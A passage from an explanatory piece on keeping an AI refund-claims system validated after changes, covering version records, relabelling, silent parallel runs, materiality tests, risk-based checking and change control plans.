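Tying labels to a policy date and scores to a model version mainly requires record-keeping. The recorded version should include the AI's instructions and the version of any judge that produced the score. When the refund deadline moves from 30 to 60 days, adjudicators can relabel only the claims made between days 31 and 60. But customers who knew the old deadline may not have submitted late claims, so the log may contain too few of them, and the firm would then need new ones.

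After a material change, the firm can repeat the observer phase by running the new version silently beside the one in use. This delays any improvement, but it can take less expert time than the original phase. If the two versions differ on 150 of 10,000 claims, blind reviewers need to check only those 150 to find out which version makes fewer errors. They would still need to check a random sample of the rest to find out whether the new version's error rate is within a fixed limit.

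### Deciding whether a change is material

If every change required a new observer phase, the firm might stop improving the AI. But the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it matters. A different image format made the kidney model useless. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit in which changing only a judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent.

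The firm should instead ask whether the change could alter the AI's decisions or the correct answers. It can partly test this by running the new version on stored claims. If no answer changes on 3,000 randomly chosen claims, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the share of decisions that change at about one in 1,000. Like any replay, this test can miss faults in the live feed.

| Change | Old labels | Old scores | New check |
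|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline moves to 60 days | Relabel late claims | Recalculate | Observer phase for late claims |
| Supplier replaces the model | Keep | Discard | Silent run beside the old version |
| Photographs arrive in a new format | Keep | Doubtful | Short silent run on live claims |
| AI may offer half the price | Relabel with the new option | Discard | Full observer phase |
| Christmas rush | Keep | Doubtful | Larger blind sample |

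The amount of checking should also depend on the stakes. Abou Mrad and colleagues would require more evidence when a change could cause serious harm, affect many patients, receive little human oversight or be hard to reverse. The refund firm might release a friendlier greeting immediately but test any change to the maximum payment before releasing it.

The firm should write these rules in advance, like its other decision rules. American medical regulators use a similar arrangement called the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes planned changes and how it will test them. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the official guidance calls for justified reference standards and separate test data but sets no validation thresholds for AI judges.

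Because small changes add up, the firm should compare each new version with the last one that passed a full observer phase, as well as with the previous version. A supplier may change a model without changing the product's name, so the contract should require notice of any update, and the firm can rerun a few hundred stored claims each week to look for unexpected changes.
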